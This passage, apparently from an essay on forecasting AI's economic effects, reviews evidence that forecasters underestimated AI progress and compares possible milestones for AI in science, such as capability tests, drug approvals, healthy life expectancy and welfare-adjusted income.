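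Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and the forecasters with the best records on world events underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

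Revenue also beat expectations. The same skilled forecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd estimates that they passed $100 billion in July. But that is only about 0.3 per cent of US GDP, and some of their customers are abroad, so a forecasting error that matters a great deal to an AI company can make almost no difference to a forecast of national output.

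Todd's results are a good reason to expect AI to advance faster than the survey's respondents predicted. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly a given advance will raise growth, because he scored predictions about capabilities and revenue. The survey's growth forecasts for 2030 remain untested.

### Other possible milestones

Milestones for AI in science could instead measure discoveries or people's health. The table compares a growth threshold with five alternatives. The last column is based on the earlier example of instant discovery, in which AI finds an excellent new drug today and the drug takes nine years to reach patients.

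| Milestone | Gains it would show | Gains it would leave out | When the drug would register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | New abilities, even narrow ones | Whether anyone benefits from them | Before the discovery |
| Research output | Advances in fields with tiny sales, such as mathematics | Whether the results are useful | Within a year or two |
| Approved treatments | New medicines, however cheap | How much each one helps | After about 9 years |
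| Healthy life expectancy | Better health, whatever it costs | Materials, software and higher incomes | After 10 to 20 years |
| Welfare-adjusted income | Longer lives and higher consumption together | New products and unpriced benefits | After 10 to 20 years, with large revisions |
| World growth above 30% | Automation of most work | Almost any advance in one small sector | Never |

Capability tests give the earliest signal, but they soon become too easy. FrontierMath went from very hard to nearly solved in about 18 months. A test score also doesn't show whether a system can do useful work outside the test. Davidson's work on takeoff suggests measuring the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. This broader measure would be more informative than any single test, though people would disagree about what counts as "readily".

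Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than world output. Market value would certainly move sooner. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and they could rise and fall sharply without any change in what AI can do.

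Counting research papers would be a poor test, because AI makes them easy to write. Counting solved problems from a list of important ones that experts drew up in advance would give a figure that is harder to inflate. But even those solutions might not be useful in practice. In mathematics, AI has solved hundreds of open problems with no known practical use so far.

Drug approvals are public and easy to count. US regulators approve about 50 new drugs in a typical year, and chance alone would move that number by about seven. A lasting rise to 100 would be obvious within a couple of years, but it might not mean much if the additional drugs were minor variations on old ones or if regulators had relaxed their standards. A better milestone would count only treatments that add, say, at least one healthy year per patient over the best existing treatment, as the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi did.

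Healthy life expectancy comes closest to measuring what people want from medicine, but choosing a threshold is difficult. US life expectancy rose by about two years between 2021 and 2023, mostly because fewer people died of Covid-19, so a rule should count only gains above the previous peak, as with GDP. A rise of five years within a decade would be extraordinary, since progress against heart disease and stroke added about as much over half a century. But even a complete cure for cancer would not meet that threshold. By common estimates, it would add only about three years, because most of the people it saved would be old enough to die of something else soon.

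Welfare-adjusted income has the opposite problem. It could include every large gain in health and consumption, but the result depends on assumptions that nobody can check. For example, Trammell and Jones's estimate for the United States turns from a large gain into a large loss if the interest rate is a few points higher. Forecasters could reduce this problem by agreeing on the value of a year of life before making predictions. If they set it at three times a year's consumption, later data on death rates and spending would determine the result, and nobody could change the value afterwards to suit the outcome.
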